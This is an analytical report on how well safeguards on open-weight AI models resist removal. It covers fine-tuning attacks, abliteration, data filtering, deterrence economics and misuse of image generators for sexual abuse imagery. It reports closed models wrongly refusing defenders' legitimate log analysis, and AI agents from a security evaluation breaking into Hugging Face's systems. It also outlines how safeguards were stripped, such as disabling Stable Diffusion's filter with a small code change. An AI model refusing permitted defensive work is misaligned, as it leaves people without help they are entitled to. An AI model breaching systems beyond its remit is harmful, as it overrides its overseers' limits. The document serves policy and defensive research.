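A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models "likely cost ~$200". The figure is not a measurement, but it is plausible. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so $200 works out to roughly $6 per chip per hour. Casper and colleagues suggest that attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Their run time is hard to reconcile with the 17 hours, but either price is within a hobbyist's budget of a few hundred dollars.

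The $200 attack did not fully remove the effect of the filtering, since the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one at the end. Full removal would cost more, by an unknown amount. The estimate also covers only the computing. It leaves out failed attempts and the work of finding and sorting thousands of relevant papers, which experts had already done for O'Brien and colleagues. If an attacker needed 40 tries to find good settings, the most *TamperBench* allowed, the computing would cost $8,000 at $200 a try and take four weeks on the same two chips. The $8,000 is most of the budget assumed for a skilled specialist. Few attackers would need to run every try to the end, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for a search of that size.

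Compute costs alone will not stop a determined hobbyist, so much depends on how hard good training data is to find. Abliteration costs almost nothing against defences that leave the knowledge in the model.

### Which attackers each method stops

No study has recruited hobbyists or specialists and observed them trying to remove safeguards. In the table below, "measured" means researchers ran an attack that someone in the tier could plausibly afford and carry out, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgement from other results. The column for casual users assumes they have the original model. Those who download an altered copy get whatever its maker recovered.

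| Safeguard | Casual user | Hobbyist | Skilled specialist | Well-resourced team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Mostly stops (measured) | Fails (measured) | Fails (measured) | Fails (measured on gpt-oss) |
| TAR | Mostly stops (measured) | Hinders, by a disputed amount (measured) | Fails (measured) | Fails (inferred) |
| SEAM, the self-destructing safeguard | Stops (measured) | Fails (measured) | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
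| Abliteration-resistant tuning | Stops (measured) | Hinders abliteration but not fine-tuning (measured) | Fails (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |
| Thorough data filtering | Stops, unless the user supplies documents (measured) | Probably stops those without good data or documents (inferred) | Resists fine-tuning alone; fails when documents are added (measured) | Probably fails (inferred) |

The entries for filtering cover only biology. The exception in the first column is less serious than it looks, because a developer would normally add refusal training to a filtered model, which would then still refuse a casual user who pasted in a paper. A hobbyist who can remove refusals faces only the filtering. The boundary between hobbyist and specialist is less clear for filtering than for the other methods, because choosing good papers takes harm skill as well as removal skill.

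Most of these measurements come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer and may not carry over to larger ones. Larger models with refusal-based safeguards look no safer. In early tests with *TamperBench*, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, slightly worse than smaller models in the same families. Removing safeguards also increases the potential for harm more in larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's score on dangerous biology by the share of harmful requests it complied with, and compared the result before and after removing the safeguards. The difference grew with size across models from half a billion to 405 billion weights.

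The effect of model size on filtering is unknown, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Each training step costs more on a larger model, which helps the defender. But a larger model may need fewer steps, and Casper and colleagues suggest that models which learn more from each example may require more extensive filtering. Filtering did little for gpt-oss-120b, which is many times larger than the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. Without more detail from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether this was due to the model's size or the filter's design.

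## The argument for stopping low-skill users

If a hobbyist can strip most safeguards from an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars or less, it isn't obvious why developers should bother with them. The usual answer is that most people who would misuse a model are not hobbyists and won't become hobbyists in order to do it. The argument has four premises:

1. Most people who misuse AI models have little technical skill.
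2. Small obstacles deter many of them.
3. The harm they do adds up to a great deal.
4. The obstacles cost lawful users little.

If all four premises are true, a safeguard that any specialist could remove is still worth having, and a developer can reasonably judge it by how many unskilled people it stops. The argument depends most on the second premise, which also has the least evidence from open-weight models.

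### Are most misusers unskilled?

The best count of actual misuse is now rather old. In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues collected 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Most involved features that require minimal technical expertise, and the most common tactics were faking a real person's likeness and fabricating evidence. They sorted the cases into 18 tactics, eight of which attack an AI system itself, for instance by removing its restrictions. Most of their examples of those eight came from researchers demonstrating a weakness, and few came from people exploiting one.

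The cases came from news reports, blogs and social media, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations are probably underreported. Skilled attackers are better at staying hidden, so the sample is likely to overstate the share of unskilled ones. Each case also counts equally, regardless of how much harm it did. The sample predates the public tool that automated the removal of refusals, so some people who would have counted as unskilled in 2024 can now do what only specialists could then.

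Despite these reservations, the premise is probably true. Few people in any large group can alter a model's weights, and some of those who can won't bother.

### Do small obstacles deter them?

An obstacle can prevent harm even if it is easy to overcome. In 1998 the British government limited how many paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one packet. Anyone could get round the limit by visiting a second shop, but Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that suicides by paracetamol in England and Wales were about 43% below the earlier trend in the 11 years after the change.

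Limits on tablet sales are only partly comparable to safeguards on AI models. Many overdoses are impulsive, and a delay gives the impulse time to pass. Some misuse of AI is probably impulsive too, such as harassing someone after a quarrel, but a professional fraudster will spend an afternoon getting past a safeguard if doing so is profitable. Each buyer of tablets also had to get around the limit personally, whereas one person can remove a model's safeguard for everyone who downloads the altered copy.

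Research on online crime provides closer evidence. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied discussions of AI on underground forums, where people trade hacking tools and ways of making money. They collected 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026. Forum users had some early success in tricking chatbots into answering forbidden requests. From late 2024 they grew frustrated, because working methods became hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. In 2026 the methods were still getting more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are making it harder for novices to use AI for crime at scale, which they say went somewhat against their own expectations as critics of the industry.

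Most of that evidence concerns closed models, though, and the friction came largely from developers noticing and blocking each new trick. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this. Hughes and colleagues found forum users turning to open-weight models for this reason, since a trick that works on a downloaded model keeps working. Safeguards did little to hold these users back; the main obstacles were that the open models were slower, needed powerful hardware and gave worse answers.

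That handicap is also shrinking. In tests from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (cited in Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). The gap had been six to ten months in the Institute's tests from the first nine months of 2025.

For open-weight models, the premise rests mainly on expert judgement. The UK AI Security Institute considers even removable filters useful, both against unsophisticated users and for companies to build into their own products. It describes its ratings of the available methods as the best guesses of technical researchers on its safeguards team. The methods include safeguards built into the model, safeguards that run alongside it, and procedures such as staged release.

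The Institute names training-data curation and full-access audits among the most important methods. In these audits, testers get the weights themselves and can measure what a maliciously fine-tuned copy would do. Both methods are aimed at people who can alter a model. The Institute thinks much less of current forms of tamper-resistant fine-tuning than of these two methods, and says an attacker can undo them in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Filters are not among its top priorities either. Because it advises combining methods, it supports the low-skill argument as a reason to include removable safeguards, but not as a reason to rely on them alone.

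### Do the harms add up?

On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people mostly used AI for schemes that earn very little each time and make money only in volume. They filled websites with generated text to collect advertising money, ran fake social media accounts and carried on romance scams with more victims at once. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Marchal and colleagues likewise found that most misuse was meant to sway public opinion, defraud people or make a profit. No single case is a catastrophe, but there are a great many of them.

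A safeguard can prevent such harm only if the model contributes to it, which is doubtful for the least skilled hackers. Hughes and colleagues found that novices got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. Sellers on the forums also advertised chatbots with the safeguards removed, and many users asked for free access. But the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had learned to hack with these chatbots or built working tools with them. The apparent developers of one such product conceded that it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on GPT-J, a small model that anyone could download. Since these people gained almost nothing even after getting past the safeguards, stronger safeguards would have prevented very little harm.

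This evidence calls for some caution because successful criminals have reason to keep quiet, as Hughes and colleagues point out, and organised gangs don't plan their work on public forums. GPT-J was also very weak by current standards, but beginners were still complaining in 2026, when forum users were adopting much better coding models.

Another difficulty is that much low-skill misuse involves requests no safeguard would refuse. A scammer may ask for a translation, a logo for a worthless cryptocurrency or text for a web page, and an honest user could ask for the same things. A model trained to refuse such requests would be of little use to honest users. Marchal and colleagues describe a growing class of misuse that isn't overtly malicious and doesn't break the tools' terms of service.

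The premise holds for AI misuse as a whole, but the argument for stopping low-skill users applies only to harm that depends on the model and comes from requests the model can identify as harmful. Sexual abuse imagery fits this description much better than fraud does.

### What do lawful users pay?

A removable safeguard barely hinders skilled lawful users, because they can remove it too. A hospital's software team or a security researcher can strip the refusals from a model as easily as a hobbyist can.

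A safeguard that stops misusers who lack the skills to remove it also obstructs lawful users who can't remove it, such as a nurse or journalist whose question happens to sound dangerous. How much this matters depends on how often the model wrongly refuses, which varies between models. A developer can reduce the problem by making refusals more precise, but can't make the safeguard restrict only the unskilled people with bad intentions.

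An incident in July 2026 shows how wrongful refusals can hinder defenders. AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commey recounts that the response team first tried to use leading closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the safeguards treated as material for an attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

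The models that refused were closed, so the team could not switch off their safeguards. It could have done so with an open-weight model, which supports the premise as it applies to skilled defenders. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on closed models and having one's own vetted model in reserve. Commey adds that nobody has measured how often defenders encounter such refusals or how much time they lose to them.

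### A model of who gains from removable safeguards

Commey combines deterrence and its costs in a single equation. The wider subject of the paper is whether withholding an AI model delays attackers more than it delays defenders, and the paper divides the people affected into three classes:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for a comparable model elsewhere if a developer withholds this one.
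- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources, and their numbers grow as access becomes cheaper and easier.
- Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who use AI to protect systems.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip a model's default safeguards, so they gain as much from a safeguarded release as from an unrestricted one. Commey thus concedes the main objection to removable safeguards. Any advantage of a safeguarded release must therefore come from its effect on opportunistic adversaries.

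The paper also gives a reason for paying attention to that class. A release adds to a person's abilities only if the person had no equivalent already. Suppose a model has usefulness q to some group, whose members find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. After t years, Commey calculates, a release has added an expected

q · e^(−λt)

to what the group would have had anyway. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95, so after one year the release gives them about 39% of the model's usefulness. By then, the other 61% of the time, they would have found a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other route, so λ is near zero and they gain nearly all of it. This doesn't show that they do more harm in total, because a sophisticated group may do far more with a smaller gain. Commey leaves that as a separate input.

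The comparison between the two kinds of release is equation 28 in the paper:

W(safeguarded) − W(unrestricted) = (δ·m − β·f·d + b_G − b_O) / ρ + I_O − I_G

W is social welfare, so safeguards are worth having when the right-hand side is above zero. The table gives Commey's illustrative value for each term except β, for which the paper has no baseline. Setting β to 1 adds the assumption that a unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm.

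| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Deterrence share: the fraction of opportunistic misuse that safeguards prevent | 0.62 |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards | 0.62 |
| f | Friction: the fraction of defensive work lost to safeguards | 0.13 |
| d | Defensive capability that an open release provides | 1.5 |
| β | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive capability | 1 (assumed) |
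| b_G, b_O | Other yearly benefits of the safeguarded and unrestricted releases | 0.34, 0.40 |
| I_G, I_O | One-time cost of being unable to recall each release | 0.38, 0.52 |
| ρ | Discount rate per year | 0.35 |

The figure for d is the direct gain to defenders (0.95) plus the extra protection from many separate organisations using the model (0.55). Sophisticated adversaries don't appear in the equation because they do the same harm under both releases, so that harm cancels out when the two are compared.

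### Working the example

Safeguards prevent 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384 units of harm a year. Defenders lose 0.13 × 1.5 = 0.195 to friction, and lawful users lose another 0.06 in other benefits, so the net gain is about 0.129 a year. Dividing this by the discount rate gives the present value of a gain that continues indefinitely, which is 0.37. The unrestricted release also causes a one-time loss that is 0.14 larger, which brings the total advantage of safeguards to about 0.51.

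The units are arbitrary, so 0.51 means nothing in money or lives. It is more informative to ask how small the deterrence share could be before safeguards stopped paying. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for δ gives

δ = (β·f·d + b_O − b_G − ρ·(I_O − I_G)) / m = (0.195 + 0.06 − 0.049) / 0.62 ≈ 0.33

With these values, safeguards are worth having if they prevent more than about 33% of opportunistic misuse. If each misuser does equal harm, that means stopping about one in three of them.

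The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. If β is 2 instead of 1, so that hindering defenders does twice as much damage, safeguards have to deter 65% of misuse to break even. That is slightly more than the 62% Commey assumes, so the unrestricted release does slightly better. Halving the assumed harm from opportunistic misuse raises the break-even point to 66%. That lower estimate of harm is plausible for hacking, given how little the novices on the forums gained from AI.

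The one-time costs are also open to question. Commey assigns a higher cost to the unrestricted release because nobody can recall it, but nobody can recall a safeguarded model either, and once someone strips its safeguards, the altered copy is just as permanent. If the two costs are equal, the break-even point is 41%.

Commey's full simulation, which uses a more complicated formula for harm, is more favorable to safeguards. On the baseline values, an immediate safeguarded release has an advantage of 0.84 over an unrestricted one. Giving the model to selected defenders first, then releasing it publicly with safeguards about 20 months later, does slightly better than either. Commey also compared these three policies with keeping the model closed, using 2,048 combinations of inputs. An unrestricted release was the best choice in 6.8% of them and an immediate safeguarded release in 43.6%.

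Commey warns that these percentages reflect the ranges chosen for the inputs and are not probabilities. The deterrence share, for instance, ran from 30% to 85%, almost entirely above the break-even point in the worked example. When Commey widened all the ranges, which let the deterrence share fall as low as 10%, unrestricted release won in 10.6% of cases.

None of the model's inputs was measured. Commey calls the values illustrative and lists six quantities that researchers would have to measure before anyone could use the model for a real decision. They include the harm from attackers whom only an easy public release would enable, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. The deterrence share isn't on the list, although Commey recommends elsewhere in the paper that developers estimate it separately from friction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the real-world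 effectiveness of safeguards on open-weight models as a key evidence gap.

So the 33% is best treated as a threshold for researchers to test, by finding out whether safeguards on a particular open-weight model deter more or less than about a third of the people who would otherwise misuse it. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring this indirectly by tracking what forum sellers charge for images that safeguards are supposed to block. If the price stays high, the safeguards are presumably still preventing some people from making the images themselves.

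### From removable safeguards to tamper-resistant ones

Equation 28 compares a model that has safeguards with one that has none. For a developer deciding whether to add tamper-resistant training to a model that already refuses harmful requests, only the additional deterrence counts, and it has to outweigh the additional friction. With the same illustrative values, each extra percentage point of friction causes a loss of 0.015 units a year. The stronger safeguard would have to deter about 2.4 more percentage points of misuse to make up for that, if nothing else changed.

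Tamper resistance would probably deter few additional casual users of the original model, because ordinary refusal training already stops most of them and they can't carry out the attacks that tamper-resistant training protects against. By itself, the low-skill argument therefore supports simple, removable safeguards and does little to justify the resources needed to make them hard to remove.

Tamper resistance could still protect against casual users indirectly, by making altered copies scarcer or worse. These copies are now plentiful. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), people publish abliterated versions within days of almost every popular model's release. Commey's equation treats the deterrence share as fixed, but it will fall if casual users learn where to find those copies. A developer who accepts the low-skill standard therefore still has a reason to care about specialists, because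 they supply the copies that casual users download.

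## Image generators as a test of low-skill safeguards

If the low-skill argument is right, even a safeguard that is easy to remove should prevent a good deal of misuse. Open-weight image generators offer the best available test of this. People have misused them on a large scale since 2022, mostly without much skill, and developers have tried more than one kind of safeguard. The worst misuse is making sexual images of real people without their consent and images of child sexual abuse. A safeguard that detects sexual images also blocks lawful adult material, because it can't detect whether the person shown consented.

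### Stable Diffusion's two safeguards

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stability AI released the first version with open weights in August 2022. It came with a filter for sexual images, and with a licence and a user agreement that the company could not enforce on private computers.

Boykis (2022) describes how the filter worked. After the model made a picture, the filter converted it into a list of numbers representing its content. It compared this list with 17 fixed ones, each representing a sensitive concept, and withheld the picture if any of them was too similar. Boykis looked into the filter after it mistakenly blocked a picture of dolphins. The filter left the model unchanged, so the model still made forbidden pictures and the filter only kept users from seeing them.

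*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone who had downloaded Stability AI's model could switch off the filter with a small change to the code that ran the model. This was enough because the model could already generate sexual images. Stability AI had trained it on LAION-5B, a loosely curated collection of pictures from the web that contained a lot of pornography and, as a researcher reported in December 2023, some child sexual abuse material.

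For version 2, released in November 2022, the company switched to training on a subset of LAION-5B from which it had filtered adult content, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, presented this as a forced choice, writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", as quoted by the user R2P2 in *NSFW Filtering*, a post on Hugging Face. (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual material.) The reason is that a model can combine things it has learned separately, so one trained on both could produce child abuse imagery even if it had never seen any.

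Many users were unhappy with version 2, partly because of the filtering. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version also made it harder to depict celebrities or imitate named artists. Mostaque attributed those changes to the way the software now encoded text, and only the loss of sexual content to the filtered data. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, the loss of artists' names angered people most. R2P2 urged anyone making adult art to stay on version 1.5.

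Others expected the restriction to be temporary. Creative Bloq quoted one user who told others not to worry because somebody would soon make it possible to produce naked celebrities again. The Decoder reported that Mostaque answered critics by pointing out that people could fine-tune the model on sexual content. Two weeks after the release, the company partly loosened the restriction. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes in version 2.1.

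### What the filtering changed

The table shows how many derivatives of each of three generations of Stable Diffusion Kamachee and colleagues counted on Civitai, a model hub that specialises in image generation. The last column is a rough estimate of the number of models with no NSFW tag, calculated by dividing the number of NSFW models by the ratio.

| Generation | Main safeguard against sexual images | Derivatives tagged NSFW | Ratio of NSFW to other derivatives | Other derivatives (approximate) |
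|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (August 2022) | Removable output filter | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Version 2 (November 2022) | Filtered training data | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| Next generation (July 2023) | No data filtering reported | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 probably overstates how well the filtering worked, because people built far fewer derivatives of every kind on version 2. Version 1 had about 200 times as many sexual derivatives and about 80 times as many other derivatives. Most of the fall therefore coincided with version 2's general unpopularity. The ratio of sexual to other derivatives fell by somewhat more than half.

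The filtering may have caused some of that unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people abandoned version 2 because it could not generate sexual content, and those who left may have included the makers of other tools. If so, the filtering had a larger effect than halving the ratio. Its effect was smaller than the raw counts suggest if most people left because of the missing artists' names. Kamachee and colleagues also mention changes in the model's design and users' preferences as possible causes. The NSFW tag covers lawful adult content too, so none of these numbers measures abuse directly.

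Researchers still got sexually explicit images out of version 2 despite the filtering, according to later work cited in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

Version 1.5 remained available, so anyone who disliked the restrictions in version 2 could easily go back to it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that more than two years after its release, people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face over three million times a month, presumably mostly for lawful purposes.

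### Add-on models and apps

A user who wants an image generator to depict a particular person no longer has to retrain the whole model. They can instead use an add-on model, a small file of extra weights that works alongside the original without changing it. Hawkins and colleagues found that someone could train one on a home computer in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 pictures, so a hobbyist could easily do it. Downloading a finished one takes almost no skill.

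Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" up to the end of 2024. Of these, 80% were add-ons. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times. In a separate sample of 15,349 derivatives from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers read the names and descriptions and identified about 2,000 models of real people, 96% of them women. They made no images, for ethical reasons.

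These figures count tools, and a model of an actress is not necessarily meant for making sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. But Civitai's rules at the time gave makers a reason to avoid such tags, so the tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images. The count also leaves out tools that people shared privately.

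In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on an anonymous forum where users ask for sexual images of real people and others supply them. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-generated images and videos, 55.8% of which depicted private individuals. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%, but one of the main sites they examined allowed only celebrities, so part of the increase comes from studying a different site.

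Cui and colleagues sorted the material with automated classifiers. The classifier that separated celebrities from private individuals was right on 88% of 100 test images. They checked a sample of 200 videos from the board, found that over 98% were AI-generated abuse, and then counted every video on the board as such. The total is therefore approximate, and it covers a single board that exists for this purpose.

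The people requesting images generally couldn't make them themselves. They posted an ordinary photograph of someone, often a person they knew, and waited for one of a few regular suppliers to respond. The most active supplier produced 780 items. Many of these images now require only one photograph, which helps explain why people without a public profile have become targets.

With apps, people don't even need to ask. Cui and colleagues cite an audit of 20 websites where customers upload a photograph and pay as little as six cents an image. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 such services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Customers never encounter the original model or its safeguards, because the operator has already dealt with them. By the price test that Hughes and colleagues proposed, a price of six cents suggests that safeguards do little to make these images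 scarce.

### How much abuse imagery investigators find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, publishes the most careful counts. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The figures imply that the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,586.

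AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF deals with. The 4,586 images were 1% of all the images it acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The AI-generated videos were about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

The size of the increase depends on what one counts. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many items, and gives 491 for 2025, up from 193 in 2024. These counts don't measure the number of victims, since the same child may appear many times and some creators produce large sets.

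The counts also miss AI-generated material that analysts mistake for photographs. Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026) says the IWF looks for signs such as obvious mistakes in the picture or a victim's own account. Detection becomes harder as those mistakes disappear. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim from earlier material. The apparent fall in still images may therefore be partly due to analysts failing to detect them.

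In the first half of 2026, a British helpline service for children received 420 reports involving sexual images that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures suggest that the problem is growing among children who contact the service, though some of the fakes may come from ordinary editing software.

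The IWF's totals show that the harm is serious, but they don't record which model produced an image or whether anyone had removed a safeguard from that model. They therefore can't be used to measure how much harm any safeguard prevented. Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap for AI-generated sexual imagery and fraud in general, where the harms are well documented but systematic data on how common they are is limited.

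### Three explanations of failure

Safeguards on open image models have not prevented widespread misuse. This could be because they were trivial to remove, because an older model without them remained available, or because a few people removed them and shared the modified models. Each explanation has different implications for how strong developers should make a safeguard.

Trivial removal best describes version 1 of Stable Diffusion, whose filter was a separate program that each user could switch off without help. Version 2 is evidence that building safeguards into the weights would not solve the whole problem. Users could not undo the filtering of its training data, but those who wanted sexual images lost very little because they went back to version 1.5.

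The fact that people could still use an older model explains version 2 well, but this should matter less as old models fall behind. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when a rival company released a better open image generator. By December, 44% of that generator's add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Users evidently move to better models when they can, so a safeguard matters more on a much better model than on one only slightly ahead of what people already have.

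If sharing is the main explanation, there should be few makers and many users, and most abuse of a safeguarded model should involve altered copies. The figures for "Celebrity" models fit this pattern. Only 2,804 people had uploaded the 34,439 models, with an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader, and one person had uploaded 975. Deleting a shared model may not end its circulation. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models shared through one archive had disappeared from their original hub at least once but could still be downloaded. However, most of these add-ons supply a person's likeness, which the original model lacked, so they don't all undo a safeguard.

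To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to trace abusive images to the exact version and add-on that produced them. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model made each image. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, but the published categories don't separate version 1 from version 2 or show which images came from altered copies. The older model would be the better explanation if most of the images came from version 1, and sharing would be the better one if most came from altered copies of filtered models.

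Researchers could also test each filtered model as its developer released it. If the unaltered model makes sexual images, its filter is poor and users didn't need to remove it. Police records could show whether offenders altered a model themselves, downloaded an already altered copy or used an app. Users' behavior after a hub removes a popular altered copy would also be informative, particularly if they switch to another model straight away.

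### Whether later, better-filtered models fare better

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten families of open-weight video models, using data from late 2025. They divided each family's share of sexual models or videos online by its share of other material. A ratio above 1 means that people use the family disproportionately for sexual content.

The safeguards developers reported did not predict the results. On Civitai and an archive of its models, the most widely used model family had 62% of the sexual search hits and 41% of the other hits, a ratio of 1.5. Its developer said it had filtered inappropriate content from all the training data. The ratio was 0.85 for a model whose developer told the researchers by email that it had filtered its data and tested for sexual content. The lowest ratio, 0.05, belonged to a model whose developer reported no safeguards.

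This is weak evidence against filtering, because the developers disclosed so little about how they filtered. The developer of the most widely misused model described its filtering in one sentence. The models' quality and ease of use probably affect the ratios too. None of the ten developers reported testing its model after fine-tuning on sexual content, so they may not have known how long their safeguards would last.

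To prevent abuse imagery, a developer can remove either sexual content or children from the training data. Creţu and colleagues tested the removal of children. They tried more than 20 automatic methods of finding pictures of children, and the best caught 94%. Missing 6% would leave millions of them in a collection of billions. They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and asked human raters whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for abuse imagery.

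They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If one attempt in five works, a user who makes 14 attempts has a 95% chance of success. Users needed at most 12 prompts to get the target picture from the filtered models with high probability, though the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After fine-tuning, the filtered models required about as few prompts as the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning could restore the ability even when the filtering had been perfect. Filtering also made the models less useful to lawful users, because they became worse at drawing playgrounds and young women.

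Creţu and colleagues conclude that current ways of filtering out children give open-weight models no protection. This is much worse than the results for biology, where O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The difference seems plausible because teaching a model to depict a common subject is far easier than teaching it a technical field, and suitable examples are easy to find. Filtering out sexual content may work better than filtering out children, but it has the same weakness. Training methods might add some protection. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 technique that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. That would stop many casual attempts, but probably not a hobbyist willing to train for longer.

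### Hosted services and the case that misuse could have been worse

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released four months before Stable Diffusion, could also make photorealistic images, but it ran only on the company's servers. OpenAI filtered its training data, screened prompts and generated images, blocked celebrities' names and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. The two models had similar abilities, so the difference in misuse probably came from OpenAI's safeguards and its control over them.

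Hosting a model gives little protection if the operator's controls are weak. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok, a closed model, began sexualising photographs of real people on a huge scale with its image editor. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of three million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That would average more than 11,000 an hour, which is higher than the first figure's peak, so the two can't both be right unless they count different things. Either is far more than the forum board produced, and these users needed no skill. The operator of a closed model can correct such a failure for everyone at once, which Stability AI could not do after releasing version 1.

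Defenders of removable safeguards can reply that without them, misuse of open models would have been worse. Kamachee and colleagues make a similar argument, that many offenders are teenagers with little skill who may give up if the tools are hard to find or use. As a parallel, they cite research finding that removing links to pirated films and music from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find the files.

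This argument is reasonable, but the history of image generators gives it only limited support. The piracy research concerns how easily people can find something, which hubs and search engines control more than a safeguard in a model's weights does. Nobody has measured how many people gave up on making abusive images because of Stable Diffusion's filter. Stable Diffusion 2 comes closest to a natural experiment, and its users mostly seem to have switched models. The fall in its ratio of sexual derivatives therefore doesn't show what share of people were deterred, because it leaves out what the same people went on to make with version 1.5.

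The reply is stronger for the first model of its kind. When Stability AI released version 1, earlier open image generators were much worse, so dissatisfied users would have had no comparable alternative. If Stability AI had filtered the training data then, someone would have had to teach the model sexual content before anyone could misuse it, which would probably have taken longer than switching off a filter. Three months later, users could avoid the same safeguard by using version 1, which lacked it.

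## The argument for designing against well-resourced attackers

The people who make abusive images with open-weight models do serious harm, but none of them could kill thousands of people that way. The high-resource standard is concerned with the few attackers who might use a model for something on that scale. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rare catastrophes make up most of the expected harm from open-weight models.
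2. People who could cause a catastrophe can also remove a weak safeguard, or hire someone who can.
3. So a safeguard that stops only novices leaves most of the expected harm in place.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first premise depends on a probability that nobody has measured, but a simple calculation shows roughly how large it would have to be for the premise to hold.

### Adding up the expected harm

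For each attacker tier, take the number of actors (n), the chance that any one of them causes harm in a given year because of the model (p), and the severity of that harm (s). Expected harm per year is the sum over all tiers:

H = Σ n · p · s

Harm that an attacker would have done anyway doesn't count towards p, so a very dangerous group that gains nothing from the model adds nothing to the total.

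In an invented example, 200,000 low-skill misusers each cause one unit of harm a year, and five well-resourced groups each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing 100 million units. The misusers cause 200,000 units a year. The groups' expected harm is 5 × 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 500,000 units a year, even though they cause none in more than 99 years out of 100. A safeguard that halved the misusers' harm would prevent 100,000 units a year, while one that halved the groups' expected harm would prevent an expected 250,000.

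The table shows what happens when only the yearly chance changes.

| Yearly chance for each group | Expected harm from the five groups | Saved by halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.04% | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 25,000 |

If each group's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 0.04%, halving the low-skill misuse saves more. Nobody could distinguish 0.04% from 0.1% by waiting to see what happens, because five groups would cause a catastrophe on average once every 500 years at 0.04% and once every 200 years at 0.1%.

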